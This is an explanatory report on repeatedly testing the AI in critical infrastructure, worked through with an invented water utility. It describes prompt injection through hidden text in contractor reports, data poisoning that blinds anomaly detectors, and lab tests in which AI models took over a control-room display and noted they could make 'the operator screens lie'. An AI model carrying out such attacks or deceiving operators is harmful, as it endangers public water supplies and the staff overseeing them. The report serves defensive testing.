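# Continuous vulnerability testing of AI systems in critical infrastructure

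## AI in critical infrastructure and how it can be vulnerable

Operators of power grids, water works, transport networks and public facilities rely on AI to monitor their processes and guard their sites. This AI can have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit or that ordinary conditions could trigger. In continuous vulnerability testing, testers look for these weaknesses by attacking or deliberately straining the AI, and they repeat the tests for as long as it stays in service.

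A hypothetical water utility might use AI in two places. At the treatment plant, an anomaly detector monitors tank levels, flows and valve positions and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. At the fence, software analyses camera images and alerts a guard when it detects a person in a restricted area. Such equipment is fairly ordinary. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls machine learning on industrial process data standard practice. Vendors are offering many utilities AI detection for their existing cameras, according to Water Online's *Adding AI Detection To CCTV At Water And Wastewater Sites*. Vector Security's *AI-Powered Cameras Deliver Real-Time Visibility, Stronger Security, and Proactive Operations* names Columbus Water Works in Georgia, which serves 200,000 people, as a customer. South West Water in England is in the early stages of a camera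 pilot at sewage treatment works, according to the University of Exeter's *Researchers develop AI to help South West Water detect pipeline problems*.

The utility's engineers would test both systems continuously, for example every month and after each update or retraining. They would feed a copy of the detector recorded plant data with planted disturbances, such as a valve whose signal reads closed while water runs through it, and count the alarms. Someone would also approach the fence crouching, on a rainy night, from the side where a hedge has grown into the camera's view, while a colleague checked whether the guard's screen showed anything. A good result at commissioning would not be enough, because the models, the site and the attackers all change afterwards.

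### Operational technology and where AI sits in it

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The United States divides it into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead federal agency, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

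Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes, as distinct from office computers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies, reproduces a definition from the US standards institute NIST that also counts fire control and physical access control as OT. A gate that uses face recognition to let people in is therefore OT, just as a pump controller is.

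Failures of operational technology (OT) have physical effects. In late July 2026, attackers targeted the OT of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota within two days. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reported that they disabled the computerised controls in the city of Braham, which shut down the well and the treatment plant until operators restored service. The attackers aimed mainly at remote monitoring equipment and programmable controllers, so the episode is not evidence about AI. However, most of the Minnesota utilities kept the water running by hand, which illustrates the use of a fallback, the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when operators withdraw or lose an automated system.

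Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges devices and computers in levels from the machinery up to the office. CISA and its partners used the Purdue model to show where AI appears in these networks.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that train predictive models or reveal deviations |
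| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, historians (archives of process data) | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
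| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | IT for business processes and decisions | Workflow optimisation with agents and language models, threat and anomaly detection across OT and IT data |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, which classify or forecast from measurements. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from lower levels. The invented utility's detector would belong at level 2 if it reads the SCADA system directly. The level matters to a tester because it largely determines how far an error can spread before a person can stop it. A maintenance planner can catch a bad recommendation before acting on it, whereas AI that acts on the controls directly can, as CISA warns, let a problem escalate before operators notice.

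The agencies' table has no separate row for camera analytics. An earlier American document is more useful for AI that guards a site.

### The DHS guidelines of April 2024

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. An executive order had given the lead agencies of the 16 infrastructure sectors 90 days to assess AI risks, and CISA, part of DHS, pooled the results. The agencies named more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists them as operational awareness, performance optimisation, automation of operations, event detection, forecasting, research and development, systems planning, customer service automation, modelling and simulation, and physical security.

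Operational awareness and physical security are the two of the ten categories that matter most for the invented utility. DHS described operational awareness as the use of AI to understand an organisation's operations more clearly. For testing, it makes sense to define an operational awareness system by what the operator receives, as AI that shows operators the present or expected state of a process. This definition includes anomaly detectors and load forecasters, which DHS might have classed as event detection or forecasting. A physical security system is AI that guards a site, for example by detecting intruders or weapons or by controlling access.

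The inventory of AI uses is more reliable than any ranking of the dangers. GAO examined the 17 assessments behind the inventory (16 sectors and one subsector) and found that all of them identified uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely a given harm was, and none fully evaluated the level of risk.

DHS grouped the risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. Tests of an operator's own AI address the second and third. Attacks using AI matter to these tests only because better tools change what testers have to imitate. DHS also borrowed four functions from NIST's framework for managing AI risk: govern, map, measure and manage. Testing falls under "measure", which, according to Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, should include continuous testing of AI systems for errors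 or vulnerabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and the deployment framework that DHS added later that year was also voluntary, as Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reported.

DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* guidelines treat AI risks to infrastructure as highly dependent on context and adopt NIST's idea of safety as something a system has "under defined conditions". Water Online makes a similar point about AI-equipped cameras, whose value depends more on the site than on the software. A vendor's test results from a dry, well-lit car park are therefore of little use for predicting how a camera will perform at a reservoir.

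### What a vulnerability in a learned model looks like

In this report, a vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system, its data or its connections that could cause harm if an attacker exploited it or ordinary conditions triggered it. Some vulnerabilities are software bugs, since AI runs on the same kinds of computers and relies on the same kinds of passwords as other software. Others are in what the model has learned, and these behave differently from software bugs.

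Take a check that a programmer might write for a storage tank. Over a few seconds, the change in water level ΔL times the tank's area A must equal the net inflow over that time:

A · ΔL = (inflow − outflow) · Δt

If she types a plus instead of a minus, the check is wrong whenever the outlet pump runs. A colleague can find the wrong character, and correcting it fixes the check.

In the anomaly detector design that Nijsse and colleagues describe as the standard baseline, engineers train a neural network called an autoencoder on recordings of normal operation. The network compresses each short window of sensor readings, x, and rebuilds a copy of it, x̂. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) until the copies of normal data closely match the originals. In service, the software measures the reconstruction error, for instance as the sum of squared differences ‖x − x̂‖², and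 raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold engineers have calibrated. The network should copy an unfamiliar state of the plant badly enough to trigger the alarm.

If someone adds recordings of a particular attack to an anomaly detector's training data as though they were normal, the network learns to reproduce them as well as it does normal recordings. When the real attack comes, the error stays below the threshold and no alarm sounds, though the detector may perform much as before on everything else. The code that multiplies the weights and compares the error with the threshold is identical in the original and compromised detectors, so a code review would not find the problem. A test set that omits that attack would also miss it. Because the fault is not in the code, repair usually means retraining on different data, which may change the detector's other behaviour.

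Explicit rules, including hand-written ones, are not necessarily better at catching attacks. On SWaT, a small working treatment plant that researchers use as a testbed, Nijsse and colleagues extracted physical relations, similar to a tank balance, from clean data. Five of these relations detected 12 of 35 recorded attacks, and nine detected 20. An engineer can read nine relations and work out which sensors they don't cover, but nobody can do this with an autoencoder's weights, so its weak spots have to be found by testing.

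Many anomaly detectors learn without labelled examples, which makes them harder to test. The model in Cognizant's *Transforming River water quality monitoring in the UK* removes trends and seasonal cycles from readings such as pH, dissolved oxygen, turbidity and ammonia, then passes the remainder to an algorithm that isolates observations unlike the rest. This approach suits a field with hardly any recorded attacks, but testers have no labels to check the results against and have to plant anomalies themselves.

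### Five classes of vulnerability

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters a model's inputs so that it gives the wrong answer, without changing the model itself. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes a simulated attack on a fluoridation process. The attacker had worked out how the process responds, and shifted it to a new target undetected by changing the control and sensor signals together.

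Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from. Nijsse and colleagues studied ten simulated plants that train one detector together, where an attacker controls three of the plants. The coordinator receives only changes to the model and cannot tell from them that the underlying data were fabricated.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a contractor's report might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to list an unserviced pump as serviced, and the utility's AI maintenance assistant might comply.

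A supply-chain compromise happens when someone tampers with a model, data set or software component before it reaches the operator. Malicious models have already been found on the public repository Hugging Face, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*. A vendor could unknowingly build one into a product.

An AI system can fail without an attacker if it meets conditions its developers did not foresee. For example, if a plant changes its dosing procedure, its detector may treat the new routine as an anomaly, and operators may spend a night answering false alarms. CISA says this kind of distraction can lead to further human error.

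The classes overlap, since a model from a public repository may be malicious because someone poisoned its training data. The evidence for them is also uneven. The detectors in the fluoridation simulation were statistical methods, not neural networks, so the simulation shows how evasion works but does not measure how a learned model would perform. One detector performed better under sensor noise, while an older one depended heavily on its tuning and handled gradual attacks poorly.

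Dark Reading described design and implementation failures as far more likely to cause trouble than attacks. It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because weather, worn sensors and changed procedures affect every site, while few face skilled attackers. One common failure of this kind is drift, a change over time in a model's input data or the process behind it. Drift can make the model less accurate, and a utility that tested only for attacks would miss it.

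### Evaluation, testing, monitoring and red teaming

Before the invented utility relies on its detector, it carries out a pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing done once to decide whether a system may enter service. CISA advises operators to start on equipment set up for testing, then use more realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and only then run additional tests in production. The utility could then run the detector in shadow mode, where it reads live plant data but its outputs don't affect operations. For the cameras, the evaluation might be a week of staged approaches to the fence.

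Continuous testing repeats such planted cases on a schedule and after relevant changes, for as long as the system is in service. For example, testers might stage 40 approaches in April, of which the cameras miss 2, and 40 more in October, of which they miss 6. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve a stated harmful result, in this case reaching the fence without an alert. It has risen from 5% to 15%. Forty attempts per round may be too few to trust this difference, but without the October round the utility would still be quoting the April figure.

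Monitoring is passive observation of a system's real inputs, outputs and performance, without planted test cases. At the utility, it means logging what the detector read and reported, and watching for odd patterns in either. Its great advantage over testing is that it covers every hour of real operation, but it is poor at revealing missed detections. A guard who checks each alert soon knows which ones were false, but he doesn't find out which intruders the cameras missed, because a blinded detector can leave the same quiet log as a period when nothing happened.

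People easily confuse monitoring with testing. Dark Reading summarised the "measure" function in the DHS guidelines as monitoring the ongoing use of AI, while Reed reported that it includes continuous testing. An operator who relied only on the first summary could keep perfect logs without ever learning what the system fails to catch.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers. It can take place before deployment or years into service, and CISA includes regular red teaming in its example of how to oversee a predictive maintenance system. A red team testing a camera system that monitors a fence would first find out where the cameras point and what the software tends to ignore, then use those gaps to get in. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces.

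An attacker's knowledge of a defence can change the result of a test, as work on poisoned detectors shows. Nijsse and colleagues built a gate that admits a plant's training data only if the data obey physical relations such as the tank balance. On two of three testbeds, the gate rejected every fabrication that broke the relations between sensors. They then gave the attacker the full list of relations and tolerances and allowed the poisoned data to be adjusted until they complied. With nine relations in force, the gate prevented 78% of the resulting loss in the detector's ability to catch the targeted attacks (95% confidence interval 57 to 97%). A tester who had tried only the cruder fabrications would have reported a perfect defence on those two testbeds.

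When a test finds a vulnerability, the utility will want to know how long it had existed. Exposure time starts when a vulnerability appears and ends when someone removes or contains it. For example, retraining on 1 March might leave the detector unable to recognise one kind of attack. If a test reveals this on 1 June and engineers fix it on 15 June, the exposure time is 106 days, and nobody at the utility knew about the vulnerability for the first 92.

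## Why a pre-deployment result stops being valid

Suppose the invented utility's evaluation of its anomaly detector finds that 5% of planted attacks go unnoticed. That figure depends on four things that the testers held fixed. They tested one version of the model, with particular settings and connections, on recordings of the plant as it ran at the time, against attacks devised by people with certain knowledge and tools. In symbols, they measured an attack success rate

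p(model, configuration, inputs, attacker) = 5%

for one combination of the four. They have no measurement for any other combination, and once the detector is in service the combination keeps changing.

Some of these changes are easier to notice than others. The utility's engineers know when they retrain the detector, but a vendor may issue an update with or without a release note. The engineers can find signs of drift in the logs, but no sign that attackers have improved until an attack happens, because nothing at the plant has changed.

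### The model version

Retraining an autoencoder changes many of its weights and may require engineers to recalibrate the alarm threshold, so the new detector can miss attacks that the old one caught. CISA sensibly advises operators to keep refining their models with new operational data, but each update replaces the detector that the utility evaluated.

Vendors also change models, sometimes without the operator doing anything. This is most likely with a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half the numbers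 were composite, and the June version of GPT-4 gave that answer almost every time, so it scored close to 50%.

The fall in GPT-4's score is weaker evidence of lost ability than it looks. The model worked through the steps before answering in March but mostly skipped them in June, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March and June versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, a much smaller gap. Most of the difference therefore came from a change in how the model responded to that instruction. The change was also unusually large. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly and, according to Chen and colleagues, found mostly shifts below 5% on common benchmarks.

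A change in behaviour can cause problems for an operator even if the model is as capable as before. For example, if another program turns the maintenance assistant's replies into work orders, a new reply format can stop that program from working. Customers have some protection if they can stay on an older version. Both versions in the 2023 comparison were available at the time, so a customer could have stayed on the March one, but only for as long as OpenAI kept it running.

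Those models are now several generations old. More recently, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested how well AI models can hack. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for security work carried out the same task. This is a single pair of models, but it suggests that a utility should repeat its safety tests even when a vendor only swaps one variant of a model for another.

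### Configuration and connections

A system can also become vulnerable while its model stays the same. Suppose that during the evaluation, a planted valve fault gives the detector a reconstruction error of 12. The alarm threshold is 10, so the alarm sounds. After a month of false alarms in operation, a shift supervisor has the threshold raised to 15. The same fault would now go unnoticed, but the evaluation report still lists it as detected.

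New connections can do more damage than new settings. The utility might first give its maintenance assistant access only to equipment manuals, then let it read contractors' reports, and later allow it to close work orders. An attacker can hide instructions in the reports. Once the assistant can close work orders, a successful prompt injection can leave a pump unserviced instead of only putting a wrong sentence on a screen. Neither risk existed when the utility tested the assistant with only the manuals.

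Operators may not know about every connection. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access to function, and that vendors may not disclose functions that make external connections. It advises operators to keep control over when AI features are on or off, and to push data out of the OT network so that the AI has no lasting access to it. Pushing data out also leaves testers with fewer connections to check. Each feature that can be switched on or off doubles the number of possible configurations, so a product with ten such features has 1,024, and no evaluation will cover them all.

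*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen's study of hacking by AI models, argues that evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk. The Next Web reported that adding inexpensive software erased the firm's ranking of the models, and that how well a model's safeguards worked depended on context and configuration. These tests treated the models as attackers, so they do not measure how a utility's assistant would fail. But the assistant's setup should still matter, because what a model can do depends on the tools and permissions around it in either role.

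### The inputs

The plant itself also changes. Drift can occur when a new housing estate raises the flow at night, a turbidity sensor fouls, or managers alter the dosing routine.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how forecasting models age. They combined four common types of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, which made 128 pairs. They trained each model on a year of data ending on a random date t₀, then tested it on data from dT days later. They ran 20,000 of these simulated deployments and calculated the relative error

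E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new. A value of 4 means that its typical error has doubled, since the errors are squared.

Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the pairs of model and dataset. The researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and models that forecast well at first, so sudden changes in the data cannot explain the result. The decline was not always gradual. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to degrade, so an engineer who found nothing wrong at six months would have learned little about its second year. A linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Some other models kept a reasonably low median error while the gap between their better and worse results widened.

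Vela and colleagues also found models that continued to perform well despite considerable drift. Relying on statistics about the incoming data to decide when a model needs attention is therefore risky, because drift may not affect the model's performance, and the model may fail even when the data looks steady. Testers have to check the model's answers as well.

It is unclear how far these results apply to infrastructure. Of the 32 datasets, 26 concerned flight delays or share prices, and none came from operational technology. All the tasks were forecasts, so the results are more relevant to a load forecaster than to a camera or an attack detector. The 91% figure is the share of pairs that got worse and does not measure how much worse they got. It is good evidence that ageing is common in forecasting models, but a waterworks could not reliably use it to choose a retest interval.

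Drift can also weaken security indirectly, without any action by an attacker. As plant conditions move away from the detector's training data, false alarms increase and staff respond by raising the alarm threshold. An attack that the detector would once have flagged may then fall below the threshold.

### The attacker's knowledge and tools

Even if the utility never changed its model, settings or plant, the evaluation would become outdated, because it measured resistance to the attackers of the time. Learning how a defence works can be enough to let an attacker defeat it, as it was with the poisoning gate that Nijsse and colleagues built. Researchers use the same kind of adaptive attack against defences for language models.

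The clearest recent evidence about tools comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in, then told language models to take administrative control of the Windows systems in one part of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, at a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A tester who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the network could withstand an AI attacker.

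The result does not show that AI can break into a well-defended organisation, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no staff were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. These conditions matter less for the comparison between models, since the older model failed on the same network. But the simulated company was a research business with no pumps or controllers.

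Booz Allen tested frontier AI models against industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the laboratory imitated a factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the network's boundaries but no code or engineering documents. They achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. One model broke through the perimeter and was active in the control zone just over 16 minutes later. In another run, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it.

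The test of the SCADA platform is the most relevant to operational awareness. A model first edited the wrong version of the operators' interface, which did not change the screens. It then looked up the active sessions, identified the right version and took over the control room display. It also found that one gateway had authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, and wrote that it could send them commands while making "the operator screens lie".

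An anomaly detector may depend on the same kind of gateway for its data. If its evaluation assumed that an attacker could falsify only one sensor at a time, this test would make that assumption look unsafe. However, Booz Allen did not demonstrate such an attack on a detector. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred it could mislead operators, but that nobody showed real operators being deceived by false process measurements.

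Booz Allen's findings, published on 6 October 2026, call for caution for other reasons too. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes them as preliminary and reports that people had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. Booz Allen did not name the models and chose the objectives itself. It also has an interest in the result, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 OT security assessments. Some defences worked, at least for a time. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, so the main gain was speed in work that would otherwise take several specialists days.

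A real intrusion had more modest results. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos, which sells OT security products and services, analysed more than 350 recovered files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. An unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT, but Claude identified a server as a gateway to industrial systems, researched the vendor's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords. The automated login attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

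Dragos concluded that current models make industrial systems easier to find for attackers already in the office network, but do not bring new OT attack techniques. The company has a commercial reason to stress the danger, so its conclusion that there are no new techniques is more credible. Its advice that utilities need better network visibility and detection deserves more scepticism, because Dragos sells both.

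Neither the factory test nor the Mexican intrusion involved an attack on an AI system, but both matter to the invented utility because they show what kind of attacker its testers should imitate. An evaluation done before Monterrey might have left out attacks that require knowledge of a particular industrial product on the grounds that few criminals have it, which is no longer a good reason.

### One-off evaluation and continuous testing compared

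The two kinds of testing share many techniques, such as planting faults in recorded data or having someone approach a fence, but they differ in purpose and in what testers can safely do.

| | Pre-deployment evaluation | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Is this system good enough to enter service? | Is it still good enough, given what has changed? |
| Object tested | A candidate version, on test equipment and then in shadow mode | The version in service with its present settings, data feeds and permissions, or a faithful copy |
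| Access | Freedom to overload, break and restart the system, but few data from real use | Plenty of data from real use, but tight limits on touching the live plant |
| Timing | Once, before the system enters service | On a schedule and after relevant changes, until retirement |
| Who tests | Vendor, integrator and the operator's project team | The operator's engineers and security staff, with outside red teams |
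| Cost of a mistake | A botched test damages test equipment; a missed flaw enters service | A botched test can disturb the plant or its operators; a missed flaw stays in service |
| Decision served | Deploy, redesign or reject | Keep, restrict, repair or switch to the fallback |

If the utility replaces its autoencoder with a different type of model, the new model needs a fresh evaluation before it is deployed. After a small change to a threshold, it could be enough to rerun the planted cases that the change might affect.

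### Two objections

Utilities already rely on equipment that needs repeated checks, such as fire alarms and standby generators, and nobody takes the checks as proof that the equipment is unfit. Some engineers would still object that an AI system in need of constant testing should not be in a waterworks at all. The objection has some merit, and the comparison with generators is imperfect, because engineers know the main ways in which a generator fails but cannot draw up a similar list for a neural network. However, removing the AI would not remove the need for testing. The controllers in Booz Allen's laboratory were conventional, and better attackers made them less secure too.

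The objection is right about some uses. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and tells operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. Operators can identify unacceptable uses by considering what would happen if the system failed the day after a test and nobody noticed until the next one. If an anomaly detector that supplements conventional alarms failed, operators would lose one layer of warning, but if a model set the chlorine dose with no independent limit, people could drink unsafe water. More frequent testing would shorten their exposure but would not make the design acceptable.

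CISA asks operators to consider whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system. A small utility that can afford the detector but not the staff to retest it should treat that as a reason not to buy it.

Later testing does not excuse a weak evaluation before deployment. No laboratory can reproduce the plant, but shadow mode lets the utility learn from live data without acting on the system's outputs. Going live early to learn from experience exposes the public to any remaining flaws until a test finds them. It also reverses the order of testing that CISA recommends.

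Some testing is only possible, or only safe, before deployment. On a test rig, engineers can feed the system readings that would make it overflow a real tank, push the system until it fails, and check that the fallback works before anyone depends on it. They can also record a baseline. Without one, if the first serious test comes after a year in service and 15% of attacks succeed, nobody can tell whether the system has deteriorated or was always that vulnerable.

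Rejecting a system is also easiest before deployment. CISA warns that once a system is in service, staff who rely on it may lose the manual skills they would need without it. The utility has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can insist on notice of model updates, the right to switch off individual AI features and enough access to run its own tests. Without those terms, it may find out about an update only when the detector starts behaving differently.

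## How a continuous testing programme runs

Once its detector, cameras and maintenance assistant are in service, the hypothetical utility needs a routine that matches each later change to the right tests. One workable routine has eight steps. Engineers complete the first four before testing begins and revise them as they learn more. They repeat the other four for as long as the systems run.

| Step | Input | Output |
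|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Purchase records, network diagrams, vendors' documents | A list of AI components, their settings and permissions, and whatever depends on them |
| 2. Threat model | The inventory, catalogues of known attacks | A list of possible attackers, what each can reach and what each wants |
| 3. Harmful outcomes | The threat model, the plant's safety limits | Measurable failures to test for |
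| 4. Test suite | Harmful outcomes, old findings, new attacks | Test cases with expected results |
| 5. Schedule and triggers | The calendar, notices of changes, alarms from monitoring | A decision about which cases to run now |
| 6. Run | The chosen cases, a test environment, safeguards | Outputs and logs |
| 7. Judgement | Outputs, expected results | A verdict on each case and an attack success rate |
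| 8. Record | Verdicts, test conditions | Findings for repair, new cases for the suite |

CISA's guidance helps with the inventory and the plant's safety limits but has little detail on building and maintaining a test suite. The most specific advice on test suites comes from guides to testing language-model software, and it needs some adapting for a waterworks.

The utility can fit all this into the software testing it already does. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post on CISA's website, Spring and Bawa argue that AI does not need a separate testing process, because software had safety risks and unpredictable faults long before AI. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. Some of its operations could run in the wrong order, a kind of fault that is hard to reproduce. The argument is convincing on scheduling, tracking and staffing,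 but weaker on what counts as a correct result. A programmer can usually specify what a function should return, but nobody can specify an anomaly detector's correct response to every state of a plant.

### Inventory and threat model

CISA tells operators to list every AI component and every other component that relies on it. The dependent components are easy to overlook. Suppose the detector's alarm automatically starts a pump that takes a water sample, and a monthly compliance report counts the alarms. A tester who planted 200 faults without knowing this could start the pump 200 times and put 200 false alarms into the report.

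For each component, the utility would record the version, settings, data sources and permissions. A script could compare the live settings with the recorded ones every night, so a change such as a raised alarm threshold would show up the next morning. AI inside purchased equipment is harder to track, so CISA recommends that operators ask vendors where their models run and require a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

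The threat model describes who might attack, what they could reach and what they would want. CISA points security teams to two public catalogues from the non-profit organisation MITRE. ATT&CK describes techniques that attackers use against ordinary networks, and ATLAS covers those against AI-enabled systems. The utility's engineers would go through ATLAS and check whether anyone could carry out each technique at their plant. Data poisoning, for example, needs a way into the training data, so it stays on the list if contractors can write to the archive of process data. For an assistant built on a language model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking whether an attacker can only send it messages, or can also plant text in its tools' output or write to its memory.

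ATLAS deals with attackers, so the plant's own staff have to add conditions such as fog, worn sensors and changed dosing routines. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI experts also fail to consider insiders. At the utility, an insider might be a technician who can relabel training data, which a firewall would not prevent.

### Harmful outcomes

Testers need to decide in advance what counts as harm. Otherwise they may report every odd output as a finding, or overlook an attack that does damage without breaking into anything.

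In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) distinguish a system's computing resources, such as servers and passwords, from the behaviour of its AI and from the operational objectives which that behaviour serves. A conventional penetration test usually succeeds when the tester gains control of a resource. For AI, they would also count a test as successful if the tester makes the AI behave in a way that violates an objective. In their example, without stealing a password or touching a server, an attacker hides instructions in material that a security team's assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, and no analyst hears about it.

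Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition of penetration has four conditions: a feasible route for the attacker, a stated threat model, observable behaviour of the AI, and a violated objective. An assistant that makes a clumsy remark about pumps therefore does not count as penetrated. The definition is too narrow for the utility because it leaves out failures without an attacker, such as drift. The utility can keep the test of a violated objective and drop the requirement for an attacker. The definition is also untested, since the paper illustrates it with an invented case and does not measure whether testers who use it find more vulnerabilities.

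A useful outcome is specific enough to measure, such as "water leaves the tank through a valve that reads closed, and no alarm reaches the control room within ten minutes". People could disagree about whether a vaguer outcome, such as "the detector fails", had occurred. The operators should help set the time limit, since they know how long they need to respond.

Testing for errors in both directions also helps. CISA gives the fictional example of a plant that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and names only the risk that faulty predictions could lead staff to replace equipment too early. Missing a real failure seems more dangerous, because the generator may run until it breaks. An attacker would probably prefer that outcome too, so a test suite that checked only for early replacement would miss the more serious attack.

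### A test suite that keeps old findings

A test suite needs both old and new cases. The old ones are regression tests, which check that a fixed fault has not returned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning every successful red-team attack into an automated regression test and requiring each new deployment to pass them all. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends starting with previously failed inputs when testing an updated model, because the earlier fixes may not work with it.

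*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite, a compact set of cases that stays the same from round to round and covers core tasks and earlier failures. Testers compare each new set of outputs with the previous baseline, using the same criteria. The wording of a language model's answers may change as long as the answers don't break a constraint, for example by introducing a factual error or revealing sensitive data.

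The same comparison works for the detector. Suppose a planted valve fault produced a reconstruction error of 12 in January, 11.2 in April and 10.3 in July, with the alarm threshold at 10. All three rounds count as passes, but the margin has shrunk from 2 to 0.3, and the next retraining could well push the error below the threshold. *AI Assurance* similarly recommends that testers report the trend in scores as well as the count of passes and failures.

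If engineers use the cases in a frozen suite to tune the detector, it will do well on those cases without necessarily improving on others. The utility should keep some cases away from whoever retrains the model and keep adding new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using a language model to generate many candidate attacks, then having human experts look for attacks that automation tends to miss, especially those that take several steps or depend on context.

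The three guides give sensible advice but little evidence of how many faults it catches. They are also about language models, so the utility would have to replace prompts with sensor recordings and staged approaches to the fence.

### Schedule and triggers

Scheduled tests catch unannounced changes, while tests triggered by an announced change shorten the exposure time after it. *AI Assurance* recommends both, with scheduled runs at least once a day. A daily run is easy when a computer replays recorded data, but the utility could not have someone crawl towards the fence every night. The right interval depends on the risk and on how many attempts each round needs.

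For a new model version, *AI Assurance* proposes rerunning every test and blocking deployment until the system matches its earlier baseline. The utility can do this with a detector it retrains itself, but it cannot stop a provider from updating a hosted language model. In that case, it would need to stay on the older version or suspend the assistant while the tests run.

*AI Assurance* recommends testing a changed prompt, and any others that depend on its output, before the change goes in. Prompts include the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave. For example, the utility's engineers might add a sentence asking for shorter answers and find that the assistant now omits safety warnings. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* also calls for testing when there are changes to how the system ranks the documents it retrieves, or major updates to the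 documents themselves.

New data sources and permissions need a different response, because they open routes that the existing tests don't cover. If the assistant gains the right to close work orders, rerunning the existing cases will only test the duties it already had. The engineers have to return to the threat model, write outcomes for the new permission and add cases before they switch it on.

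A monitoring alert shows that something may have changed but not what, so the next tests should separate the possible causes. If false alarms double in a week, engineers might replay the old regression cases to check the model, then feed it last month's recordings to see whether the cause is in the new data.

To keep up with newly published attacks, someone at the utility has to read security notices, decide whether a technique could work against the utility's systems and turn it into a test case. CISA advises operators to update their threat models regularly with AI-specific attacks. It also wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a notice should also trigger tests.

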